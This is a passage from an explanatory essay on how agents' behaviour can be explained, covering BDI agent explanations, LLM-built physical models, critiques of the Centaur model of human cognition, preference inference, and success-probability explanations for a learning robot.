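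People trusted the systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. Median trust was 3.5 versus 3.0 out of 5 for the pancake robot, and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. With no explanation, the medians were 3.33 and 3.5, not significantly different from those of either other group. In two of the six situations, people who read full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations reduce trust.

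However, participants didn't always prefer the shorter, contrastive explanations. In direct comparisons, they preferred the contrastive version in two situations and the full version in two others, with no significant preference in the rest. In one situation where they preferred the full version, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation was "I have a spatula." This answers someone who expected the robot to toss the pancake, but someone who wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment would need to know that the first side was ready.

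Wang and colleagues asked 33 people to rate six types of explanation for unexpected actions by a kitchen robot. Explanations that gave the key circumstances, such as a closed door, averaged 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness, and those that listed many of the robot's beliefs averaged 3.88. Explanations that named only the goal averaged 1.59, and those that named only the action averaged 1.53. The low score for goals makes sense, since a person who has given the robot a task already knows the goal. People were also more likely to want an explanation when an action surprised them, and each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds by 3.3.

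*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) reports an earlier survey in which people ranked five explanations from a phone assistant that had unexpectedly bought a bus ticket. Some explanations included a preference, namely that the bus was the fastest way home and the assistant assumed that speed mattered most to the user. Including this preference multiplied the odds that people would favour an explanation by about 11, compared with 2.3 for beliefs and 1.7 for goals. People therefore liked preferences most, but when options tie, the coffee agent's rules can give a preference that the agent does not have.

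All three studies measured opinions about imagined situations. None of them tested whether the explanations helped people predict what the agent would do next.

### Checking, changing and extending a model

If the parts of a model have stated meanings, people can check them one at a time and change them when the world changes. Frochte and Schmidt (2026), in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, tested these advantages on models of devices rather than agents. They gave AI agents based on sixteen language models a description of a device and measurements of its behaviour, and asked them to build a model of it in Modelica, a language for modelling physical systems. The agents had to assemble the model from a library of standard components, such as springs and coils.

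Four of the devices were simulated: a weight on a spring, a sled on a spring, an electric motor with a flywheel, and a battery-powered drive train. The fifth was a real switching magnet. For the simulated devices, Frochte and Schmidt knew how much sensor noise the measurements contained. A correct model's error should be about equal to the noise, and they accepted errors of up to √2 (about 1.41) times the noise. Nine of the language models met this standard at least once, and they succeeded in 85 of their 138 attempts on the simulated devices.

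An engineer can compare each parameter of such a model with a data sheet. In 76 of the 85 successful models, every quantity that Frochte and Schmidt had chosen to check was close enough to its true value. The other nine had no counterpart for at least one of these quantities.

Frochte and Schmidt then tested whether the models could be adapted. They raised one property of a device, such as the mass of the weight, by half and made the same change in the models. All 39 successful models of the weight and the motor still met the standard. Black-box models fitted to the same measurements missed it every time, by a factor of about a hundred or more, but they were at a disadvantage because nobody had adjusted them for the change. For the weight, Frochte and Schmidt could translate the black-box model's numbers into a mass, a spring and a damper. Once they changed the right one, the model also met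 the standard, though the translation had supplied the physical structure it lacked.

A white-box model should also work outside the range of the measurements if its structure and parameters are right, but the evidence for this was more mixed. With inputs three times as strong, all the successful models of the weight still met the standard, but so did the black box. Some of the motor models had errors of up to 6.3 times the noise. The worst were those with the least accurate inductance, which the original measurements had barely revealed.

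The six-room planner's owner can adapt it in the same way. If builders wall up the right door, the owner can delete that door from the map and work out the new route before the robot moves. The learning robot would need new experience to correct its Q-values.

### Missing theories, wrong theories and large models

The kitchen robot's explanation starts from the belief that the dishwasher door is closed. If a neural network derived that belief from a camera image, the explanation can't go back any further, because no theory describes how the network did it. There can also be gaps later in the process, as in *AgentSpeaX*, where the explanation program ignores internal actions whose conditions and effects nobody has specified. Winikoff and colleagues also warn that agents may become harder to trace when language models write their plans, because those plans lack a stable structure.

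A wrong theory is harder to notice than a missing one because it may fit the data. The simulated drive train lost energy to drag that increased with speed. Some of the successful models included this drag, but others had a constant friction force instead. Both versions met the standard because the speed varied so little in the experiments. An engineer who asked where the energy went would therefore get a different physical explanation depending on which model she had. The measurements of the sled also left its friction uncertain. Only 6 of the sled's 19 successful models passed the test with a changed device, although 11 of the others failed narrowly on a single experiment.

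A model can also be correct but too large to follow. Frochte and Schmidt note that a reader can easily find the parts of a pendulum in its equations, but not the parts of a product with several hundred equations. Building the model from named components helps because the reader can study one component at a time. With BDI agents, people can instead ask narrower questions. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees of goals and plans and found that once full explanations had more than ten reasons, the typical contrastive explanation hardly grew with them. The answer about a single action therefore stays short, but understanding the whole agent still requires reading the whole tree.

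### Right names, wrong content

The most surprising failure in the study by Frochte and Schmidt was a physically impossible model of a drive train, in which a battery powers a motor that turns a load through a gear. Over twenty seconds, the modelled motor took in 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy. Yet the model reproduced the battery current and the output speed to within 1.03 times the sensor noise in every experiment the AI agent had received, including one the agent had not used for fitting. It also passed five tests that the agent had never seen, and all its components came from the permitted library.

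In a motor of this type, a single constant k connects the electrical and mechanical sides. When the motor turns at speed ω, it generates a voltage of kω, and a current i produces a torque of ki. The electrical power it converts (voltage times current) and the mechanical power it produces (torque times speed) are therefore both kωi. The library has a component that uses the same k for both sides, but the AI agent built the conversion from separate pieces and fitted the constant twice, getting 0.614 for the voltage and 1.158 for the torque. As a result, the motor delivered 1.158/0.614 ≈ 1.89 times as much energy as it took in.

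The measurements couldn't reveal the mistake because other errors cancelled it out. The current follows the equation

L × di/dt = U − Ri − kₑω

where L is the inductance, U the battery voltage, R the resistance and kₑ the constant for the voltage. If L, U, R and kₑ are all too small by the same factor, the factor cancels and the current stays the same. In this model they were all about 1.87 times too small. The torque had its own constant, which was nearly correct, so the speed came out right too. More measurements of current and speed would not have helped. A comparison of the energy going in and out exposed the error immediately, and a data sheet for the battery and motor would have done so as well.

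Anyone who used this model to explain the motor's current would name the right parts but give the wrong values for them. Frochte and Schmidt found this error in only one of the 68 models with a motor that they checked. They present it as proof that such a failure can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does.

A milder version appeared in the models of the switching magnet. The magnet's builder read seven of them, including two that behaved too similarly for the builder to tell which was better. One had dimensions close to the real ones, and the builder would have adapted it for a new design. The other contained lengths and areas that matched nothing in the device, and the builder would have refitted it from scratch.

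These results concern devices, and there is no law like the conservation of energy for checking a model of an agent's beliefs and preferences. But errors in such a model can cancel in the same way. Suppose a delivery robot avoids a wet floor when the probability of slipping, multiplied by the penalty for a fall, is greater than the penalty for a detour. One outside modeller assumes a probability of 10% and a fall penalty of 20, and another assumes 20% and 10. Both get an expected penalty of 2, so they predict the same detours. The first would explain a detour mainly by how bad a fall would be, and the second by how likely a fall was. The modellers can't tell from records of the detours which explanation is right, so they would need independent information, such as the robot's code or a penalty its owner had set.

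The problem can remain even with access to the code, because a programmer can give a belief a misleading name. Suppose the coffee agent has a belief called "Ann is in her office" but sets it from her calendar. If a meeting is cancelled but stays on the calendar, the agent will go to the kitchen and give Ann's absence as a reason, even though she is at her desk. The belief did influence its choice, but the accurate explanation is that her calendar showed a meeting. To find this out, someone has to check how the program sets the belief as well as its name.

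## Black-box models: what predicting an agent explains

A black-box model is fitted only to an agent's recorded choices. It doesn't name the agent's parts, so it can't misname them, and it may predict the agent's choices better than any theory does. Psychologists disagree about how much such a model explains, and much of their recent debate has been about Centaur, a model of human choices.

### Fitting a model to choices

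Suppose a café has a record of what one customer ordered on each visit, along with the prices and the time of day. A neural network trained on part of this record gives every possible order a probability for each visit. The modeller usually scores each prediction by its negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the customer's actual order. Lower scores are better. A probability of 0.8 scores 0.22, a coin flip between two options scores 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 scores 2.30. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average score, and the modeller then tests the network on the remaining visits.

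The finished network can predict what the customer will do in a given situation. The modeller can also edit the input and compare the predictions to estimate what she would do in a different one. If the network gives her a 70% chance of ordering coffee at £3 and a 40% chance at £4, the owner can tell that the price probably mattered when she ordered none yesterday. He can understand this explanation and act on it, even though it doesn't describe what went on in her head.

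A black-box model's answers about changed situations are less reliable than its forecasts. Suppose the café only discounts coffee in summer, when this customer prefers cold drinks, and the record leaves out the season. The network will learn that low prices go with few orders. It may forecast next summer correctly, but if the owner asks about a discount in January, it will predict that the customer orders less coffee. A modeller with even a rough theory of shopping would see that something was wrong, but the network has no such theory to check its answer against.

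### How Centaur works and how well it predicts

Centaur predicts what people do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with about 70 billion weights (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of a text.

The researchers built a dataset called Psych-101 by collecting 160 experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, and rewriting them by hand as text. In one experiment, participants had to learn which trees grow best in each of two gardens. The text gives the instructions and then lists, for each tree in a participant's session, its leafiness and branchiness, the button the participant pressed and the resulting points.

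Binz and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on these texts, continuing its training on a narrower kind of data. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Only the participants' responses counted towards the score, so the training favoured predicting people over completing instructions. The researchers did not specify how people remember, learn or decide.

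The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with Llama without fine-tuning and 14 established models from psychology and statistics. These included a version of prospect theory, which describes how people make risky choices, and reinforcement-learning models similar to the six-room robot. Centaur predicted people better than the specialised model in all but one of the experiments they compared.

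Three further tests used experiments that were not in Psych-101. The first was a two-step choice task with a story about magic carpets instead of the spaceships used in Psych-101. In the second, people chose repeatedly among three options with unknown payoffs, while Psych-101 has such tasks only with two options or more than three. The third used logic questions from a law school admission test, and Psych-101 contains no logical reasoning tasks.

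| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story (magic carpets) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New structure (three options) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The numbers are average negative log-likelihoods. In the first row, Centaur assigned people's actual choices a probability of about 64% on a typical trial, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Scores in different rows aren't comparable because some tasks are harder to predict.

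The comparison put the specialised models at some disadvantage. In the three-option test, the specialised model did little better than guessing, which would score 1.10, but its parameters came from a two-option experiment. In the main test, each specialised model had one set of parameters for everybody. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists typically fit such models to each person. Centaur's input includes everything the participant has done so far, so its predictions can adjust to individual habits. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict every response without the earlier ones, in two experiments where each trial stands alone, it only matched the specialised models.

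Later work suggests that such models are much less dependable in unfamiliar experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned fourteen smaller language models on Psych-101. With the right settings, a model with 0.6 billion weights matched their reproduction of Centaur on new participants. In familiar experiments, all fourteen beat the best language model that had not been fine-tuned, but only three did so in 18 new experiments.

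### Digits, milliseconds and the missing theory

Cognitive scientists reacted differently to Centaur from the start. In The New York Times (2025), Russ Poldrack called it "pretty impressive". Olivia Guest argued that its predictions reveal little about the mind because the researchers built it without a theory of cognition.

In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers, Puebla and colleagues tested the model on tasks that normally expose human limits. Jeffrey Bowers gives some of the results in a comment on Mayo's *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026). People can repeat about seven digits from memory, but Centaur could often recall 256 correctly. In a reaction-time task, it could respond accurately in one millisecond, or in any other time the researchers asked for.

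These answers about a changed situation are badly wrong. Someone who used Centaur to predict how people would do with a longer list of digits would conclude that people could remember it. Centaur has no built-in memory limit like the human one, and fitting it to people's choices evidently didn't create one.

Bowers and colleagues also object that Centaur never faced a severe test. Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, counts data as good evidence for a claim only if the test could have exposed the claim as false. Bowers complains that Binz and colleagues measured how well Centaur predicts withheld data and never manipulated an experiment to test a hypothesis. The tests with new stories and tasks go somewhat further, but they also measure prediction. Bowers and colleagues doubt that psychologists would learn much even from a Centaur that behaved like a person in every test, because predicting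 behavior successfully doesn't explain it.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that a theory of cognition rules some behaviour out. For example, no serious theory allows memories of events to become more available as time passes. But if people's memories did work that way, researchers could train a model like Centaur to predict their behaviour just as well. Orr and colleagues therefore describe Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, though they praise the dataset and the scale of the collaboration.

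Binz and colleagues had already conceded part of this in their paper, which presents Centaur as a step towards a theory and leaves the theory itself to future research. Bowers submitted his critique to *Nature*, which had published Centaur. By his account, the editor declined it, replying that the researchers had acknowledged that Centaur is not a theory and that nobody should expect it to match people in extreme situations. Bowers answers that a limited short-term memory is not an extreme thing to expect from a model of human memory. He is right, and this matters to anyone who wants to explain memory, though much less to someone who only wants to forecast choices in experiments like those in Psych-101.

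### What information the predictions depend on

Another group of critics asked what Centaur's predictions depend on. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, two researchers at Zhejiang University, altered the text for the four tasks that Centaur predicts best, including the one with the gardens. They made three versions:

- One had no instructions but kept the description of each trial.
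- One had nothing except the participant's button presses.
- One had false instructions, which ordered the model always to output the letter J.

Liu and Ding reasoned that a model that understood the task would do no better than chance with missing instructions or only the button presses, and would answer J every time with the false instructions. Centaur still predicted people better than the specialised models in all four tasks with missing or false instructions, and in two with only the button presses. Its predictions were always best with the original text, so the missing information did make some difference. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

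The order to output J is a weaker test of Centaur than it looks, because Binz and colleagues trained the model to predict participants, and the rest of the text describes participants who were obviously not following that order. A person asked to predict those participants' next choice would sensibly ignore the order too.

The result with button presses alone is more informative. People's choices in an experiment are related, for instance because some people tend to repeat themselves, and a model can use these patterns without any information about the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, attribute much of Centaur's advantage to them. They found that Centaur beat specialised models even without a task description, but did worse than specialised models in other tasks when the earlier choices were removed.

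Live Science asked Binz and colleagues about the Zhejiang study for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no response by publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that four tasks were too few to refute the approach but enough to shift the burden of proof.

Oh and Gobet have since tested the idea of a shortcut more widely, using 27 experiments and eight of their smaller models. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived when they altered the text:

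R = (ln k − altered score) / (ln k − original score)

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the score for guessing. If a model's score in a two-option task rises from 0.44 to 0.48, R is (0.69 − 0.48)/(0.69 − 0.44), or about 0.84. The average R was also about 0.84 when Oh and Gobet removed the instructions, so the models lost little of their advantage over guessing. When they cut the instructions to a minimum and replaced what participants saw and earned with vague phrases such as "some points", R fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing. When they left little more than the earlier choices, R was −0.26.

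On average, then, these models couldn't predict people from earlier choices alone. They seem to need the information the participants had. But phrases like "some points" are unlike the texts in the training data, so the wording may have caused some of the loss. Oh and Gobet also didn't run this test on Centaur itself.

### Predicting a player and playing the game

A model can predict an agent very well and still behave very differently from it. For example, a woman might play two slot machines for 100 rounds. The left machine pays out more often until round 50, and then the right one does. She starts on the left and switches at round 56, after noticing the change. A model that always expects her to repeat her last choice will be right about 98 of the 99 choices after the first. If the same model plays the game itself, with its own choices as the input, it will never switch from the left machine.

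Namazova and colleagues use a similar example to explain why they had Centaur play as well as predict. In a game like this one, Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did. When Centaur played the game itself, it adapted to the change less clearly than Llama did, and in some runs it never switched. In a card-sorting test outside Psych-101, a specialised model both predicted and played better than Centaur.

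The evidence from another task, the horizon task, is contradictory. People choose between two options with unknown payoffs, and they explore more when they have several choices left, because they can still use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur didn't show this pattern when it played. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored about as much as people did and scored about as well, averaging 54.1 to their 52.8. Similar averages can result from different patterns of choices, which may explain part of the disagreement.

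Having a model play the game is a more informative test of whether it explains an agent than having it predict the agent's next choice. Suppose a woman is choosing between two slot machines. "She chose left because she chose left last time" would accurately predict her choices, but it leaves out the payouts, which are the reason she eventually switched machines.

### Using a black box to repair a theory

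Scientists can also use a black-box model to find mistakes in a theory they can read. Human choices are noisy, so even a good theory will mispredict some of them, and a wrong prediction alone doesn't show whether the theory is flawed or the choice was noise. Scientific regret minimisation, a method that Oh and Gobet trace to work by Mayank Agrawal and colleagues in 2020, uses a black-box model to help tell these cases apart. A choice that both the black box and the theory fail to predict may well have been noise, but if only the theory fails, it is probably missing a pattern. Researchers look for what choices of the second kind have in common and revise the theory.

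Binz and colleagues tried this with an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts had rated each product 1 (good) or 0 (bad), and the experts' ratings were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The original study had considered three strategies. In each one, a person multiplies the ratings by a set of weights, adds them up and tends to choose the product with the higher total:

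- **Weighted adding** uses the weights 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.
- **Equal weighting** uses 1 for every expert, so it just counts good ratings.
- **Take-the-best** uses 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Each weight is larger than all the later ones together, so the best expert who rated the products differently decides.

Binz and colleagues gave the participants' choices to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning, and asked for an explanation. One explanation it generated was that people count the good ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formula that fitted the choices better than the three original strategies.

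They compared the models by the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, which combines a model's fit with a penalty for flexibility:

AIC = 2m − 2 ln L

Here m is the number of parameters fitted to the data, and L is the probability that the model gives to all the observed choices with its best-fitting parameters. A lower AIC is better. An extra parameter raises the first term by 2, so it lowers the AIC only if it increases ln L by more than 1. The strategy from DeepSeek-R1 had an AIC of 181.7, while Centaur's was 72.5, so much of what the strategy missed was predictable.

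The researchers then examined the ten choices on which Centaur had the greatest advantage. In these, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings but the support of a better expert. In one, the four experts gave product A the ratings 1, 0, 0, 1 and product B the ratings 0, 1, 1, 1. The strategy predicted B, which had three good ratings to A's two. The participant chose A, which take-the-best also favours, by 1.125 to 0.875.

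People were evidently not using the best expert only for ties. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict rule with an average of the two strategies, in which a parameter σ between 0 and 1 sets the share of take-the-best:

total = σ × (take-the-best total) + (1 − σ) × (number of good ratings)

In the example, A's total is 2 − 0.875σ and B's is 3 − 2.125σ, so A's is higher when σ is above 0.8. With σ fitted to each participant, the refined model had an AIC of 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's, and a person can read the refined model.

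This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single experiment. The researchers also scored the refined model on the same choices they had examined when they designed it. The AIC penalises the extra parameter but doesn't correct for this reuse of the data, so new participants would provide a fairer test. The method also can't reveal a pattern that the black box fails to capture. Oh and Gobet consider their own models trustworthy for this purpose only in the kinds of experiment those models were trained on.

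The NOMIS Foundation press text *AI that thinks like us* credits Centaur with bridging interpretable theories and predictive power. In this case, the researchers used Centaur to find where to look, and the formula they wrote afterwards provided the explanation.

Even a readable formula may not show how people make their choices. Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine rules of thumb and don't use weighted adding. But the average of two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Here its weights are 1, 1 − 0.5σ, 1 − 0.75σ and 1 − 0.875σ, or 1, 0.55, 0.33 and 0.21 if σ is 0.9. Someone who trusted the experts to these degrees and added up their weighted ratings would make the same choices as someone who blended the two rules of thumb. The experiment is therefore evidence against the weights 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, but not against weighted adding in general.

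### One policy, three sets of reasons

Inferring an agent's goals from its choices is harder still, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They explain a policy in terms of a reward function, which specifies how much the agent values each action in each situation, and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into a policy. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour often assume that the planner is more or less rational and then work out the rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens if the agent may be irrational in unknown ways, as people often are.

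Suppose a man uses a drinks machine with two buttons, tea and coffee, and always presses tea. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Value of tea | Value of coffee | What he presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the higher value | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lower value | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Indifferent: presses tea whatever the values are | 0 | 0 | Tea |

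All three explanations predict that he will press tea tomorrow, and watching him for longer won't show which is right. If he turns out to press coffee in the mornings, we can fit the first explanation to this by giving coffee a higher value in the mornings, the second by giving it a lower value, and the third by adding a morning habit. But a colleague who wants to bring him the drink he values more should bring tea if the first explanation is right, coffee if the second is, and either drink if the third is.

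Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. So even an observer with a complete record of what an agent would do in every situation can't rule out any goal without knowing something about the planner.

Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation, barely favors the rational explanation over the anti-rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that specifies both the planner and the reward function. They assume a reasonable programming language, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign take little code. The anti-rational explanation is the same program as the rational one with two signs reversed, so it needs only slightly more code.

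The indifferent explanation, which is the shortest program for the policy with every reward set to zero, does at least about as well. Any correct combination of planner and rewards also produces the policy, so the shortest program for the policy can't be much longer than that combination. It may well be shorter, since a true account of a person would have to include real goals and a long list of biases, and label each as one or the other. Simplicity can help a modeller choose a program that predicts the man at the machine, but it can't help her divide that program into what he wants and how he pursues it.

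### What could settle the reasons

An observer can narrow the choice by assuming something about the agent. Many models of choice use the softmax rule, as the six-room robot does. With two options, the rule is

probability of tea = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of tea − value of coffee)))

where β sets how strongly the values affect the choice. Suppose the man presses tea only 88% of the time. A β of 2 and a difference in value of 1 would produce this, but so would a β of −2 and a difference of −1. If the observer assumes that β is positive, tea must be worth more to him. She still can't tell how much more, because a β of 1 and a difference of 2 fit equally well.

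People often make the same assumption about one another, and it usually serves them well. It goes wrong when someone acts against their own goals. An observer who relied on it would conclude that a smoker who is desperate to stop but keeps failing values cigarettes above stopping. She could add that people who express regret have probably made a mistake, which would help with the smoker, but that is another assumption about how people work, and she can't derive it from the record. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions can solve the problem, but they deny that observation and a preference for simple explanations can replace them.

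Access to the agent's internals can provide some of the missing evidence. If a robot pressed the buttons, an engineer could change the number it stores for tea and see whether it still pressed tea. If its choice changed, she could reject the explanation that it is indifferent. The code alone wouldn't show whether the number is a value or a cost, but for a robot like the one in the six rooms, she could look at how it learned. Its Q-values rise after a reward, and it favours actions with high Q-values, so there is good reason to say it seeks reward.

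Nobody has this kind of access to a person. Binz and colleagues found that the numbers inside Centaur predicted participants' brain activity better than those inside Llama did, but neither the numbers nor the brain scans are labelled with beliefs and goals. Researchers can sometimes interpret a very small network fitted to people's choices, but such a network is also only a model of people from the outside.

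Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, would reply that a goal doesn't have to be a separate part of the agent. On this view, it is correct to say that a chess player wants to win if this is a good way of predicting her. It is, because it helps an onlooker forecast her moves in positions nobody has seen before, which a list of her past moves can't do. However, the onlooker would make the same forecasts by assuming that she wants to lose and always picks the move that serves this goal worst. That description sounds absurd because people already assume that others are roughly rational. Forecasting her next move doesn't require this assumption, but a friend who wants to help her needs it to work out what she wants.

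## Explaining a learning robot by its chance of success

The developer of a learning robot can read the numbers behind each of its choices, which nobody can do with a shopper or a bird. But a visitor who asks why the robot went right will learn little from those numbers. Cruz and colleagues therefore suggested explaining each action by its probability of success, the chance that the robot reaches its goal after taking that action.

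### Why a Q-value means little to a visitor

In one example, a user watches the robot leave room 0 by the right door and reads an explanation, which is either that moving right has a Q-value of 0.744 or that it gives the robot a 95.8% probability of reaching the table.

The user can't tell whether 0.744 is high or low, because that depends on the reward and discount the developer chose. If the robot had earned 10 points instead of 1 for reaching the table, and lost 10 for taking an exit, the same experience would have produced a Q-value of 7.44. The best action can even have a negative Q-value. In *Explainable Robotics Systems in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz gives an example from a small grid where the best move has a Q-value of −0.181 and a 73.6% chance of reaching the goal.

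A percentage has a fixed scale, and most people have seen one in a weather forecast. The robot's chance of success also refers to its goal, so it partly answers the question "what for?". Cruz and colleagues worked on how to calculate the percentage and did not build a program that writes the explanations.

### Three ways to calculate it

The simplest method is to count. For each pair of room and action, the program records how often the robot has taken the action (T_t) and how often it did so in an attempt that ended at the table (T_s):

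chance of success = T_s / T_t

If the robot has left room 0 by the right door 40 times and reached the table on 28 of those trips, the estimated chance of success is 28/40 = 70%. The program stores the steps of each attempt so that it can count them as successes if the robot reaches the table. Cruz and colleagues give the memory needed as s × a × l × n, where s is the number of states (here, rooms), a the number of actions, l the average length of an attempt and n the number of attempts. This seems too high, because their algorithm starts a new list for each attempt, so it needs only the two tables of counts and the current list. Counting still wouldn't work for a robot that steers by camera, since it would see most images only once.

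The second method learns the chance in the same way as the Q-values. The robot keeps a second table of success values, P, and corrects one of them after each move:

new P = old P + 0.3 × (success + P of the next action − old P)

Here "success" is 1 when the robot reaches the table and 0 otherwise, with no discount for delay. If the robot makes three successful trips by the same route, the value for the door before the last one reaches 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 on the second trip, and the value for the door out of room 0 reaches 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.027 on the third. If the robot keeps succeeding, all of these values approach 1. It has to store s × a extra numbers, which is eighteen for the six rooms. A robot with a neural network would need a second network.

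The third method needs no additional memory because it converts the Q-value itself. A reward R that lies n steps beyond the current action is worth about R × 0.9ⁿ, so a developer can work backwards from a Q-value to the distance n. Cruz and colleagues then turn the distance into a chance of success, which simplifies to

chance of success = (1 − σ) × (1 + ½ log₁₀(Q/R))

where σ is the probability that a move goes astray. They replace results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1.

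For a Q-value of 0.744, a reward of 1 and no stray moves, the logarithm is −0.128. Half of that is −0.064, so the chance of success is 93.6%. The preprint's example gives 95.8%, which would need a Q-value of about 0.824. Even after perfect training, a door out of room 0 can only reach 0.81, so either the 0.744 or the 95.8% is probably a mistake.

### How closely the three methods agree

Cruz and colleagues trained 20 simulated robots for 300 attempts each and averaged the results. After 50 attempts, the counting method gave a 48.09% chance of success for the left door, 70.46% for the right door and 64.24% for staying put. The figure for staying lies between the other two because a robot that waits still has to leave by one of the doors. They suggest explaining the robot's choice at this stage by saying that it moved right because moving right had the highest chance of success.

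They then used the counts as a baseline for the other two methods, with a noisy copy of the counts as a control. The table gives the mean squared error (the average squared difference from the counts) for taking the left door, taking the right door and staying in room 0.

| Estimate | Every move works | 10% of moves go astray |
|---|---|---|
| Learned success values | 0.0117, 0.0110, 0.0178 | 0.0153, 0.0171, 0.0161 |
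| Converted Q-values | 0.0095, 0.0065, 0.0083 | 0.0058, 0.0068, 0.0045 |
| Counts with added noise | 0.0187, 0.0245, 0.0226 | 0.0271, 0.0166, 0.0218 |

The square roots of the squared errors give a typical error of 7 to 10 percentage points for the converted Q-values and 10 to 13 for the learned values. After 50 attempts, the right door was only about 6 points ahead of staying put, so errors of this size could change which action looks best.

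The conversion formula did best, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Cruz and colleagues had chosen its constants to fit its curve to those of the other two methods. The counts are also an imperfect baseline because they cover all of training. If a robot fails on 20 of its first 50 trips through a door and never fails again, its count after 300 trips still gives a 93% chance of success (280/300).

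The methods' estimates differed most for a bad action. In room 1, the left door leads off the floor, so a robot that chooses it can succeed only if the move goes astray. After 300 attempts with 10% stray moves, the estimated chance of success for this door was 4.76% using the counts, 14.60% using the learned values and 22.67% using the converted Q-values. The 22.67% estimate would badly mislead someone deciding whether to stop the robot at that door. For the correct door, the three estimates were much closer, at 86.91%, 93.75% and 85.93% respectively.

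### A robot that never fails

Suppose every move works as intended and a fully trained robot always takes an action with the highest Q-value. It will reach the table every time. The conversion formula nevertheless gives these figures:

| Action | Q-value | Formula | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either door out of room 0 | 0.81 | 95.4% | 100% |
| The next door | 0.90 | 97.7% | 100% |
| The last door | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
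| Staying in room 0 for one turn | 0.73 | 93.1% | 100% |

A visitor who heard "95.4%" would expect about five failures in a hundred trips, but there would be none. With these Q-values, even a robot that still used the softmax rule would fail less than once in a thousand trips.

The formula actually measures distance to the reward. With a discount of 0.9, it subtracts about 2.3 percentage points for each further step. If the robot had to pass through 45 doors in a row and never made a mistake, the formula would still give it a 0% chance of success at the first door. The result also depends on the developer's settings. Changing the discount from 0.9 to 0.99 would raise the figure for the first door from 95.4% to 99.6%, even though the robot would take the same route.

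The formula's 95.4% would be much too high even if the discount stood for a real risk. The encyclopedia entry *Q learning* mentions that the discount can be read as the probability of surviving each step. If the robot had a 10% chance of breaking down between one door and the next, its chance of reaching the table from room 0 would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which is the Q-value itself.

Mixing up speed and safety can also make the riskier route look safer. Suppose another floor has a safe route with ten doors on the left and a riskier route with three doors on the right. At the last door on the right, the robot has a 10% chance of falling out. The left route has a Q-value of 0.9⁹ = 0.39. On the right, the last door is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, so the first is worth 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.65. The robot goes right because the shorter trip makes up for the risk. With σ at zero, the formula gives the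 right route a 91% chance of success and the left route 79%, but the true figures are 90% and 100%. It would therefore be false to explain that the robot went right because that route had the best chance of success.

Rewards for partial success cause another problem. Cruz and colleagues also applied the formula to a simulated arm that sorts six objects using camera images. The arm earns 0.4 for each of the first five objects and 1 for the last, so R is 3, and it loses 1 if it misplaces an object. After training, the suggested explanation was that grabbing an object had a 59% chance of success and moving left had a 38% chance. They had no counts to check these percentages against. An arm that always sorted five objects and then misplaced the sixth would collect 2 − 1 = 1. Ignoring the discount, the formula would give it a 76% chance of success, although it never finished the task.

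### Is the explanation faithful?

The six-room robot chooses its actions using its Q-values and a softmax draw. A developer could delete the counts and the learned success values without changing what the robot does. They can support a true statement about the robot's record, such as "it has reached the table on 70% of its trips through this door", but it would be false to say that the robot chose the door because of that record.

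The converted Q-value, by contrast, comes from the number that influenced the robot's choice. For positive Q-values, it ranks the actions in the same order, so it correctly shows which one the robot rated highest. But it isn't the chance of reaching the table. A more faithful explanation would be "the robot rated this door highest because it estimated that going that way would earn the most reward, giving more weight to earlier rewards". This is less catchy than a percentage, but a visitor could still follow it.

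Cruz and colleagues warn that a robot may give a wrong explanation early in training, before it has enough experience, and that people may trust the explanation too much if it sounds coherent. The ten-door example shows that the same thing can happen after training is complete.

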